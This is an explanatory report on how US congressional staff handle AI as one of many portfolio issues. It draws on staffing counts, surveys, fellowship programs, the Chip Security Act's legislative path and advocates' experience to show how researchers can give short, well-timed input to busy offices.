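# Congressional staff who cover AI among many other issues, and what this means for researchers who advise them

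## How congressional offices divide up work on AI

Members of the United States Congress, in both the House of Representatives and the Senate, rely on staff for most of the detailed work. Staffers draft bills, recommend how to vote, write the questions members ask at hearings, and meet lobbyists and constituents. *Congressional staffing*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, opens with Senator Ted Kennedy's estimate that staff do 95 percent of the drafting and negotiating. Researchers who want to inform Congress about artificial intelligence (AI) will therefore mostly speak to staff.

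Irwin reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (2026) that for the vast majority of congressional staffers who deal with AI, it is one of several topics they cover. For this reason, fellows, former staffers and advocates say researchers should keep policy input brief, put the most important request first, and deliver it before the decision it is meant to inform. Policy input means the information, analysis, proposals or draft text that outsiders give to an office.

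How many issues congressional staff cover and how researchers should advise them are separate questions, though people often conflate them. Anyone can answer the first by counting staff and subjects, but that count doesn't show what kind of help ends up in a memo or a bill. A staffer with six subjects and no time to read might benefit most from a single page, or might benefit more from an expert who drafts the amendment and answers calls for a year.

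### Who does what in a personal office

A personal office is the staff who work for one representative or senator, in Washington and in the home district or state. Travis Moore, a former congressional staffer, likened Congress to 535 small businesses in an interview with Bannan for *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021), and members run their offices largely as they like. The fullest general description of the jobs is in *Congressional Staff* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress. Analysts there coded 1,377 advertisements for personal-office jobs from roughly December 2014 to February 2025.

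The chief of staff is the member's most senior aide, who advises on strategic priorities and runs the office. In the House, the chief of staff usually also handles hiring, salaries and the budget. The legislative director leads the policy team and briefs the member. House legislative directors commonly cover a few issues themselves. Senate legislative directors may manage a dozen or more people, and spend more time on vote recommendations and following floor proceedings.

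Legislative assistants come next, and one of them generally covers AI. Each advises the member on a set of issues, known as a portfolio, drafts bills and amendments, writes memos, floor statements and talking points, and meets with advocacy groups. Legislative assistants often answer constituents' letters too, but legislative correspondents, most of them in entry-level jobs, research and write most of the replies. Some correspondents in the Senate also cover issues of their own. Fellows join for a limited term, often paid by an outside organization, and do work similar to a legislative assistant's.

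Members' job ads for legislative assistants often list the issues the assistant will cover, which range in number from one to nine. The legislative director can reassign issues when someone leaves or the member joins a new committee. Offices have no standard way to assign AI. A bill on AI chip exports goes to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and in a member's personal office it may go to whoever covers foreign policy. A bill on the federal AI standards center goes to the House Science Committee, and in a personal office it may go to whoever covers technology.

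Job titles are a poor guide to how offices divide their work. The Congressional Research Service analysts found that offices gave similar titles to jobs with different tasks, and different titles to jobs with much the same tasks. They attributed this to members' differing approaches to their work and to the different resources of House and Senate offices. A Senate "counsel," for example, may have a portfolio just as a legislative assistant does. The analysts could not tell how representative their sample of job advertisements was, because offices fill many jobs by promotion or word of mouth. The advertisements also describe what members hoped to get from a hire, which may differ from the work the staffer ends up doing.

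### Committee staff, and what a new majority changes

Committee staff work for all the majority or minority members of a committee, on the subjects in its jurisdiction. A staff director runs each side's staff, and the policy staff below are usually titled professional staff member or, if they are lawyers, counsel. They handle little constituent mail, and their portfolios are narrower than that of a legislative assistant, who follows AI for one member across every committee that deals with it.

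Technical knowledge tends to start with the committees. Irwin reports that committee staff prepare briefings for the committee's members, and personal staff then interpret the briefings and adjust them to their own member's priorities. A researcher who explains a technical point to a committee staffer may therefore reach many offices at once, though each will put the point in different words. Members who sit on other committees get this knowledge less directly. That is part of why Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who sits on Ways and Means, Ethics and the China Select Committee, is hiring an AI fellow. Irwin is a reporter summarizing the usual route, and knowledge also reaches offices in other ways, as the chip bill below shows.

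The party that controls a chamber hires most of its committee staff, so an election that flips the chamber can replace much of the committees' expertise in a few weeks. Democrats won at least 258 House seats in November 2026, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They also won the Senate, according to CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). Both chambers therefore change hands in January 2027, and Democrats will pick most of the few AI specialists that committees employ.

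Congressional offices have other posts to fill first. Macagnone reported in *Now hiring* (2026) that the incoming majority was looking above all for lawyers to investigate the Trump administration. House Democrats still had to settle committee rules, including who could issue subpoenas, and lawmakers had to set committee funding. The House spent $13.1 million on its Judiciary Committee in 2025. In *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs*, Newhouse (2026) reported on efforts to bring people from federal agencies into Congress, where lawmakers expect their experience to improve oversight.

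The turnover affects some of an outside researcher's contacts more than others. A legislative assistant to a re-elected member will probably still have the same job in January, while a Republican committee staffer may have moved to a smaller minority staff or left. Bills that have not become law by then expire when the old Congress ends, and members who still want them must reintroduce them.

### One bill from idea to floor

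The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have some way of checking whether the chips have ended up in forbidden countries. The bill's path through Congress shows which staffer matters at each stage.

The House's China Select Committee investigated DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and the committee's report on DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips prompted the legislation, according to Asianet Newsable. The select committee has technology-focused staff but cannot mark up a bill, so the proposal needed a sponsor and a different committee. At this early stage, the useful contacts are investigative staff and the sponsor's legislative assistant, who can work with evidence of a problem and a rough remedy. Junior staff matter too. In a 2015 dissertation cited by 80,000 Hours, Sara Hagedorn found that even the most junior staff develop ideas, some from outside groups, and take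 them to the member.

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, and it went to the Foreign Affairs Committee the same day, according to *Chip Security Act* on the legislative tracker wtfvote.us. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports that seven colleagues from both parties were original cosponsors. Before a bill is introduced, the sponsor's legislative assistant turns the idea into text and looks for cosponsors through counterparts in other offices. Researchers can help the assistant by providing draft language, definitions that an engineer would accept, and a clear answer on whether what the bill requires can be built.

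It was hard to get a clear answer on whether the chip tracking required by this bill was feasible. When lawmakers introduced the bill, they said the technology existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do it, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. If Foster's account is right, the most useful technical input on the bill went directly to a member, while the public record suggested that tracking might not be feasible.

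A committee may next hold a hearing, though many bills never get one and the tracker lists none for this bill. If there is a hearing, staff help choose the witnesses and write members' questions and statements. Researchers can help by suggesting a witness who explains the subject well, or by sending a few questions with the likely answers. Julie Chon, a Senate Banking Committee staffer after the 2008 financial crisis, picked two outside experts to present to senators and staff on derivatives. Strong rules on derivatives went into the draft bill soon afterwards. 80,000 Hours sees this as a sign of how much staff influence who gets heard, although the experts were adding to a case that others were already making.

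Markup is the meeting at which committee members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it forward. Committee staff manage the text, while legislative assistants to committee members prepare amendments and vote advice. The House Foreign Affairs Committee marked up the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, replaced the original text with a substitute, and approved it 42 to 0. The day before, the advocacy group FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) briefly summarized the bill and three others and requested yes votes on all four. The alert was short and well timed, but the unanimous vote is not evidence that it persuaded anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill had also gained urgency from an indictment the previous week, in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with allegedly diverting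 Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

Members explained the same vote in quite different terms. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast spoke of the Chinese military and an AI arms race. Huizenga talked about security practices, innovation and support for the Trump administration's AI plan. A technical summary has to stay accurate when members restate it in such different ways.

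AI bills that clear committee often go no further. The House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write the federal AI standards center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, and by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Party leaders, advised by their own staff, decide which bills get floor time. When a bill does come to a vote, a legislative assistant writes the member a recommendation, and a one-pager, a single-page summary of a problem and a request, suits that task. The legislative correspondent needs a plain explanation to use in the letters that follow.

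Sponsors can avoid the wait by attaching a bill to one that Congress has to pass. Huizenga had already drafted the measure as an amendment to the 2025 defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under negotiation for the next defense bill. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to consent, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defense package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Committee and leadership staff settle the wording of such packages, and by then they can make a small fix at most.

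*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) is an outside critique that arrived at that point. It pointed out on November 18 that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections, which an exporter's customer could prepare for, when it ought to require random or short-notice ones. It also objected that the committee's text allowed longer deadlines than the May 2025 version, and guessed that industry pressure was the reason. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, thought it was probably too late to change the deadlines. The better time to raise both points, the first of which needed only a sentence, was the ten months between the bill's introduction and its markup.

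### Fellows from outside

Two programs supply many of the technically trained people who do this work for a limited time. Moore founded TechCongress in 2015 because Moore had needed such help as a staffer, and its first fellows started in 2016. It has since placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress, including 15 in January 2026, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. The program now counts journalists, geneticists and economists as technologists, and its focus areas include energy and government services, so a fellow may well have little to do with AI.

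Early-career TechCongress fellows, who have two to six years' experience, will serve from January to October 2027 on a stipend of $6,500 a month, according to *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. They choose a personal office or a committee with the program's help and report to a senior staffer there. Like other staff, they do research, explain technology to members and colleagues, write legislation, and prepare hearings and markups. Senior fellows, who need at least eight years of work or postgraduate study, had a full-year term in 2026 with an optional extra month, according to TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*.

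The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the Horizon Fellowship, which focuses on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. It places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Placements for the 2027 cohort last up to two years, and the network has more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The institute's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* listed placements of 6 to 12 months for the previous cohort. Applicants need knowledge of their field but no policy experience, and the program trains fellows before they start.

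The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for Horizon fellows to work on policies in which their funders have a stake. Horizon replied that its fellowship does not serve a specific policy agenda and that applicants' ideology plays no part in selection. That reply is about how Horizon chooses fellows rather than who pays them, so a congressional office that takes a fellow still has to decide how much the funding matters for the bills the fellow works on.

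## Staffing counts and surveys of how thinly staff are spread

### Staff who work only on AI

Irwin reported in the publication Transformer that, as of October 2026, no House member appeared to have anyone in a personal office who worked only on AI. Representative Moran plans to hire an AI fellow, in addition to the office's legislative staffer, for the Congress that opens in January 2027. Moran told Irwin that every other office has a designated person for AI, but "it's one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle."

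This evidence comes from reporting, and Irwin hedged the finding and gave no office-by-office count. The finding also doesn't cover the Senate or committee staff. Moran was describing other members' offices from the outside while announcing a job that would set his own apart. Colin Raby may have been an earlier exception. The Washington Examiner described him in 2025 as a former "AI specialist" for Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, but he spent much of his time building AI tools and teaching colleagues to use them, which is a different job from advising a member on AI bills.

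TechCongress publishes what its fellows work on, which allows a proper count, though the fellows are an unusual group. The 2025 edition of TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* covers 14 fellows, and the 2026 edition covers 15. None of the 29 had AI as their only subject. Seventeen had AI along with other subjects (eight in 2025 and nine in 2026), and the other 12 had portfolios that did not mention AI.

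Some of these were close calls. One 2026 fellow covered "AI and emerging technologies for national security" for Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican. A 2025 fellow with the House Judiciary Committee's majority handled AI policy related to free speech, government oversight and antitrust. Counting both as AI-only would still leave 27 fellows who were not. A fellow whose listed subjects are export controls and semiconductors may still spend most of the week on AI chips.

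The tally is not representative of ordinary staff, because TechCongress recruits fellows for their technical knowledge and offices take them on to work on technology. A typical legislative assistant probably covers a broader mix of issues, and the portfolios of fellows who stay on hint at this. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* lists the new portfolios of five 2025 fellows whom congressional offices hired. One had covered AI and science policy for one senator, and took on AI, technology, innovation, export controls and data center permitting for another. A second had worked on privacy, data security, autonomous vehicles, digital trade and AI in healthcare in a House office, then became a legislative assistant there and took on labor and trade, manufacturing, consumer protection, telecommunications and emerging technologies. A third kept the four subjects they had covered as a fellow.

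### Fewer committee staff, and less money for policy staff

House committees, where a specialist in one subject fits most easily, have about half the staff they had at their peak. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted 2,233 committee staff in 1992, 1,258 in 1995 and 1,170 in 2023. Most of the drop came after Republicans won the House in 1994, having promised to cut committee staff by a third. The number fell from 1,947 that year to 1,258 the next. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, argues that the House never recovered from that cut. But committees had already lost 286 staff in the previous two years, when Democrats held the House.

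Petersen worked from House telephone directories, which may omit some staff and include some who have left, so small changes from year to year mean little. The choice of starting year matters more. The fall is 38 percent when measured from 1977 instead of the 1992 peak.

The Senate has regained most of the committee staff it lost. Petersen and Wolanin (2023), in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, counted 1,216 committee staff in 1992, 915 in 1995 and 1,194 in 2022. Senators also have far more personal office staff than House members do, with about 42 each in 2022, 25 of them in Washington. A House member had about 15 in 2023, eight of them in Washington, and the House allows no more than 18 permanent staff per office. The eight in Washington include the chief of staff, the scheduler and the press secretary, so only a few people are left to cover every issue before Congress.

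House members have also spent a smaller share of their office budgets on policy work over time. Crosson, Furnas and colleagues (2021), in *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices*, sorted 120,000 personal-office staff by their main responsibilities, using payroll records from 1993 to early 2015 and a staff directory that lists policy portfolios. The median office spent 27.1 percent of its allowance on legislative staff in the 1995–96 Congress and 18.3 percent in 2013–14. The dollar amounts were close ($230,869 and $225,768), so offices spent most of the growth in their allowances on other things. Constituent service and communications staff ended the period with a larger share than they had in 1993–94. When office budgets shrank after 2010, members cut legislative staff rather than staff who deal with constituents and the press.

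Crosson and colleagues found a similar decline in policy staff in both parties and under both parties' majorities. This suggests that the cause was not a conservative effort to weaken Congress as part of shrinking government, which should have affected mainly Republican offices. The decline occurred in the offices of long-serving members and was faster when a new member took over a seat. They conclude that members get less out of policy experts than out of staff who help with reelection, because party leaders now control most major legislation and either party could lose its majority at the next election. Payroll records cannot show members' motives, but if this explanation is right, members have partly chosen to have so few policy staff.

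More recent payroll data show little recovery. Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* reports that House staffing rose in 2023 along with office allowances, then began to fall in 2025 after budgets stayed flat. The number of staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. Interns have taken over some of their work, and more than 5,750 worked in member offices during 2025. Interns and other temporary staff now make up about 19 percent of the workforce, compared with 21 percent for legislative staff. Most interns leave within months, so a researcher whose first contact in an office is an intern may lose that contact before a bill reaches markup.

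### What staff said about their workload

Academics and think-tank researchers surveyed congressional staff about their working conditions in the Congressional Capacity Surveys. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices on management, has also surveyed staff about their working conditions, mostly senior staff.

| Survey | When | Who was invited | Replies |
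|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Management Foundation | 2016 | Senior staff | 184 |
| Congressional Capacity Survey | August–November 2017 | Professional staff in Washington | 441 of 8,485 (5%) |
| Congressional Capacity Survey | 2019 | Congressional staff | Roughly 350 |
| Congressional Management Foundation | January–February 2022 | Staff whom peers recommended | 128 of nearly 400 |
| Congressional Management Foundation | August–November 2023 | Mostly senior staff | 138 of about 2,723 (5%) |

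The Capacity Surveys come closest to counting the subjects each staffer covers. In *Congressional Brain Drain*, Furnas and LaPira combined the two rounds and reported that the average legislative staffer works on two to six issue areas every day. An average would normally be a single number, and their brief does not give the wording of the question. It also does not define an issue area, so AI might count as its own area or as a small part of technology. The figure describes a day's work and may not reflect a staffer's full portfolio, since someone responsible for nine issues might work on four of them in a day.

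More than 65 percent of staff worked at least 50 hours a week, and 20 percent worked at least 60. Staff had spent an average of 3.1 years on Capitol Hill, and 43 percent planned to leave by the end of the current Congress. Roll Call's *Will COVID-19 close the revolving door?* (2020) attributed the turnover to low pay, which in effect has taxpayers training future lobbyists. Turnover is not clearly getting worse, however. The Congressional Research Service compared House staff in 2006 and 2016 and found that the median time in a job was unchanged for 13 positions and had risen by six months or more for three.

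LegBranch, a website about Congress's capacity to do its work, gave a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points for the 2017 survey. That margin covers only chance error from random sampling. Since 19 out of 20 people did not reply, the larger worry is that those who did reply differed from those who didn't. The busiest staff may have had no time to answer, or the most frustrated may have been the most eager to, and nobody can tell from the replies which effect was stronger.

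The Congressional Management Foundation's 2023 survey, apparently its latest, also probably included few of the people who handle AI from day to day. The foundation invited chiefs of staff, legislative directors, communications directors and district directors, among others, but not legislative assistants as a group. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports that 81 percent of respondents felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs. That percentage leaves out people who gave neutral or "don't know" answers, which tends to push it up.

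An older survey by the Congressional Management Foundation did report results for policy staff separately. It asked staff whether they usually had enough time to get everything done. Overall, 33 percent said no, as did 48 percent of those in policy, legislative and research jobs. Roll Call covered the survey's release in *Survey Details Challenges, Upsides for Capitol Hill Staff* (2012).

Senior staff were much more satisfied with the expertise available to them than with the time and resources members had to use it. Brookings' *From staff cuts to lagging technology, Congress has a capacity problem* reports that in the foundation's 2016 survey, 68 percent were at least somewhat satisfied with access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise inside the legislative branch. Only 24 percent were satisfied that members had enough time and resources to understand and deliberate on policy, and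 62 percent were dissatisfied.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of staff who were "very satisfied" with their access to expertise rose by 20 percentage points. Goldschmidt attributes the increase to recent efforts to modernize Congress, but some or all of it could come from a change in whom the foundation surveyed. For *State of the Congress 2022* (Goldschmidt 2022), the foundation and a partner group sought out staff with a reputation for caring about Congress as an institution, whereas in 2023 the foundation emailed senior staff in general.

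If time is scarcer than expertise in a congressional office, a long report mainly adds to the expertise the office already has. This is the best support in the surveys for keeping policy input short, but it supports practical help with drafting equally well. LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018) similarly reports that most staff surveyed believed they had the skills to draft legislation and conduct oversight, and concludes that they lacked resources, particularly in the House.

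### An illustration of the time left for AI

Suppose a legislative assistant works 50 hours a week, split evenly over six issue areas, so each area gets a little over eight hours. If technology is one of the six, and AI is one of four technology topics, AI gets about two hours a week. Reading one 40-page report at three minutes a page would take those two hours.

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The two hours also have to cover reading, meetings, memos and constituents' questions about AI. On the same assumptions, an assistant with only two issue areas would have about six hours a week for AI. Staff don't split their weeks evenly, though. AI may take up every working hour before a markup and none in the month after, so the same report could get a careful reading one week and none the next.

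### The case for hiring more staff

Outsiders can adapt to busy offices, but Congress could also hire more people, which Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, favors. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, he calls privately funded technology fellowships broadly positive but asks why Congress relies on them when it "can just hire it itself." Companies already have plenty of people to send. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists reported working on AI at least once in 2025, or more than six for every member of Congress, though many of them presumably had other issues too.

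Congress once had its own technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office produced some 750 reports at the request of committee leaders. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the reports. The committees that requested them received the full versions, and every member of Congress could get a summary. Congress abolished the office in the 1990s as part of the same Republican push for smaller government that cut committee staff. At the time, the office cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money.

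The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 to take over some of this work. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar told Transformer that it was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

In late October 2026 Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to bring back the old office as the Congressional Office of Technology, with the Republican Jay Obernolte and three Democrats as cosponsors. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year. Two weeks would be far quicker than a full study and quick enough for many hearings, but too slow for an amendment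 that appears the night before a markup. The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request for such an office was $6 million, but Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving it, told Transformer that a true equivalent would cost closer to $100 million.

Lenhart, a technologist and aide in Congress from 2020 to 2023, would rebuild the committees first, drawing on experience of what committee staff achieved in a large antitrust investigation. Furnas and LaPira want higher pay, an end to the cap on staff numbers, and more of each office's money spent on policy work. The payroll study suggests that the last would be the hardest to get. Members gave legislative staff a shrinking share whether their budgets were growing or falling, so a larger allowance could simply pay for more press staff. Committees might do the same with extra money, since Crosson and colleagues note that communications staff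 were the only kind of committee staff on whom spending had risen overall.

Few politicians will argue for more congressional staff, even those who know what their offices lack, because voters often assume Congress already has too many, Transformer reports. This is a bigger obstacle than cost, since even $100 million would be a tiny part of federal spending. Lenhart noted that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries promised in November to make Congress a check on the president again but listed no plan to rebuild its staff. Similar bills to revive the technology office failed in earlier Congresses, and the current one has until the start of January to pass.

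## What fellows, staffers and outside researchers report

### Inside the offices

Anna Nickelson, a roboticist, spent 2025 as a TechCongress fellow with Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat. She covered AI, cybersecurity, broadband, social media, data centers and telecommunications, but committee business took up most of her time, according to her *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*. For every hearing or markup Luján planned to attend, the team spent two to five days on a briefing memo. They researched the topic and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, looked up the senator's record on the subject, and condensed it all into a few pages. An outside paper might supply a sentence or two of that memo. The team then wrote questions that Luján could ask and a witness could answer within the five minutes each senator gets.

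News often disrupted Nickelson's plans. One morning she rewrote hearing questions while brushing her teeth because of a flood in New Mexico, and she lost another day to the theft of $400,000 worth of lobsters from a trucking company. She followed up with people and returned to long projects during recess, when members leave Washington. Her committee was unusually busy, though, and was on its twelfth markup of the year when another fellow's committee held its first.

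Joel Burke, a TechCongress fellow in 2022, worked for a House member and then for Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. His *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* advises newcomers to start building a "braintrust" at once, meaning trusted people they can call about issues outside their expertise. He found lobbyists useful, especially former staffers who knew how bills move. A meeting with a university in the member's district heavily influenced his ideas for legislation on skilled immigration and entrepreneurship. He estimates that he spent hundreds of hours in meetings that could have been emails.

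Burke now leads on AI for Rounds, according to the program for the *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a training course run by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. He is the only one of the 24 staffers with biographies in the program whose listed portfolio is AI alone. Sydney Hess, who supports Senator Mark Kelly's work on AI, also covers space and science, banking, public safety, homeland security, immigration and appropriations.

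Trusted contacts matter even more in the account by Sheril Kirshenbaum, a fisheries biologist who joined a Senate office about 20 years ago. Colleagues called her a "science person" and gave her issues ranging from clean energy to toxic waste sites. *"R&D" Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) describes her later interviews with 30 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and legislative assistants about where they get scientific information. Nearly all ranked guidance from party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists above expertise from universities, think tanks and nonprofits, and none would call a scientist first with a question about science.

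One legislative assistant told Kirshenbaum that visitors bring in supposed crises all day and that 95 percent of the time they aren't telling the truth. The figure is surely a guess, but a shorter document doesn't solve the problem of whom to trust. A staffer can read a stranger's one-pager in three minutes and still have no idea whether to believe it. Experienced staff ask people they know, while newer staff more often turn to the Congressional Research Service or search the internet. A researcher without contacts might therefore reach newer staff by publishing a clear explanation that is easy to find. Kirshenbaum asked about science in general, and doesn't explain how she chose the 30.

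Travis Moore's reason for founding TechCongress fits this pattern. In 2013 the House was about to vote on a cybersecurity bill, and Moore had to recommend a vote to Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, Moore (2021) recalled needing to know what counts as personally identifiable information and what it would mean to anonymize data. Moore found nobody on Capitol Hill who could explain, so he asked a tech company's lobbyist. A good one-pager would have answered both questions, as would a phone call to an independent expert, if Moore had known one.

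### Advocates' accounts, from 2023 to 2026

The most detailed account by an outsider, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, is now more than three years old. In it, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus, then at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, held in May and June 2023 with congressional staff, most of them legislative assistants or legislative correspondents. Orpheus described their general attitude as that of "a busy staffer with 100 priorities" who had not had time to learn about AI but was eager to. Staffers asked what a large language model was and how many companies were building the most advanced systems.

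About 10 percent of offices were considering introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Many staffers asked whether Orpheus had draft legislation, meaning a short version of the proposal written like a bill. Orpheus regretted not having any, and also regretted that the accompanying paper ran to more than 20 pages. Part of the problem was that Orpheus had written the paper for different readers, in response to a federal agency's request for comments. Halfway through the trip, Orpheus started carrying a printed one-pager.

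Orpheus and hath acknowledge that staffers are polite to visitors, so friendly meetings proved little. Orpheus looked instead for staffers who sent further questions, shared drafts or made introductions. Orpheus concluded that most of the trip's value came from finding a few allies and getting to know them. About four staffers both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation. In a later note, Orpheus wrote that arguing that AI matters for security had become less useful, and recommended explaining specific risks and bringing concrete proposals.

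By 2026 more of the pressure was coming from members themselves. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that staff increasingly come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI," with no further direction. A staffer in that position needs options more than a warning. Some staffers also have to digest very long texts, such as the nearly 270-page draft AI framework that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Hammond thinks the shortage of technical talent is worst on the right. Scientists may be making that shortage worse, since staffers from both parties complained to Kirshenbaum that scientists mostly approach Democratic offices.

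ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, has published two widely read posts on briefing lawmakers, both about the United Kingdom. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports 140 introductory briefings to members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Only 14 were with staff alone. Torres, an advocate who offers handouts for meetings with US offices, credits ControlAI for material and describes one handout as drawing on "140+ congressional briefings", although those briefings were for UK legislators.

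Lessons from briefing British lawmakers resemble the American ones. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, identifies staff capacity as the main limit, since members of the Commons typically have three to five staffers, many of whom work mainly on constituency matters. García Martínez recommends plain language, points that a lawmaker can repeat from memory, and persistent follow-up. After one lawmaker interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", García Martínez began raising next steps earlier.

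About a third of the lawmakers in the first round of briefings agreed to support ControlAI's campaign statement. But adding a name to a statement takes much less staff work than amending a bill, so the rate is weak evidence of what a congressional office would do. The later post does quote one American advocate, who writes as Mass_Driver. In December 2024, Mass_Driver surprised staff in at least five congressional offices by telling them that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

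### Where the advice comes from

The reason to keep a paper short is that staff have little time to read it. If a team has a few days to research a hearing and a few pages to report its findings, its memo may leave out a paper that doesn't state its main point until page 19. The right length depends on the reader. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, said in AAAS's *"Where's the science?" asks Congress's only PhD scientist* (2018) that handing a member 40 pages is unlikely to work, and that a 10-page white paper should go to staff.

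Lack of time is only one obstacle. In *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* (2025), published in Issues in Science and Technology, researchers at George Mason University describe their interviews with congressional staff who handled energy, natural resources and science. Staff were more likely to report trouble using scientific information when their office had not yet made up its mind on an issue. They blamed lack of time, the way the information was presented, the difficulty of finding it, and not knowing whom to ask. Cutting a paper from 30 pages to one doesn't help staff know whom to ask unless the page includes a phone number.

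Researchers should prioritize their recommendations because an office can act on them in only a few ways. It can question a witness, write an oversight letter, draft or cosponsor a bill, offer an amendment or decide how to vote. Some of these options depend on the member's committees, and in 2023 most offices did not want to lead on AI. If a researcher sends ten recommendations, the staffer has to pick one and may well pick the easiest. It may be best to ask an office that wants to lead to introduce a bill, while another office might only be willing to cosponsor it. García Martínez also suggests deciding in advance which parts of a proposal are essential and which to concede.

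Timing matters because staff turn to a subject when their schedule requires it. They need amendment text before a markup and suggested questions before a hearing, since the questions are useless afterward. Recess is the better time for a first meeting or a long paper.

Researchers were getting similar advice decades before the AI boom. William Wells's handbook *Working With Congress*, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science first published in 1992, lists 17 "cardinal rules." A former Senate committee staffer, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, says they include preparing well in advance, using staff time effectively and keeping the bottom line in mind. House committee staffing was at its peak in 1992, so the later cuts can't be the whole reason for the advice. The advice may have lasted because staff still face the same constraints, or because each generation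 of advisers repeats what the previous one taught.

### A constructed example

Suppose a researcher has written a 30-page paper on AI incident reporting. It compares AI with aviation and medicine, discusses several definitions of an incident, and makes eleven recommendations. A Senate subcommittee has scheduled a hearing on AI failures for a Wednesday. One senator's legislative assistant covers AI, telecommunications and trade. On the Friday before the hearing, the researcher sends the assistant a short email containing four things.

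| What the researcher sends | What it contains | Where the assistant can use it |
|---|---|---|
| One-pager | The problem (developers may learn of a serious failure that nobody else hears about), the evidence, and the main objection (companies may report less if reports become public) | The background part of the memo |
| One request | Support a rule that developers report serious incidents to a single federal agency within 72 hours | The senator's position and talking points |
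| One hearing question | "If your model caused a serious injury tomorrow, which federal agency would you have to tell, and how soon?" | The senator's five minutes |
| Offer of follow-up | A 15-minute call before Wednesday, and draft text defining a "serious incident" if the senator wants a bill | Checking the memo now, and drafting later |

The one-pager takes three minutes to read, while the full paper would take an hour and a half at the same pace. The researcher links to the paper and gives page numbers for the main claims so the assistant can check them.

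The researcher's email leaves out ten recommendations, one of which may be better than the one it kept. The researcher chose the reporting rule because a senator can raise it with a witness on Wednesday. Leaving out the definition of a serious incident is a bigger loss, because that definition would determine whether the agency received twenty reports a year or twenty thousand. A single page has no room to argue for it properly, so that argument has to wait for the call or the draft text.

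If the researcher had heard about the hearing only on Tuesday, the question alone would probably have been worth sending. For a markup, the assistant would need the reporting rule written as an amendment.

### When Congress wanted more than a page

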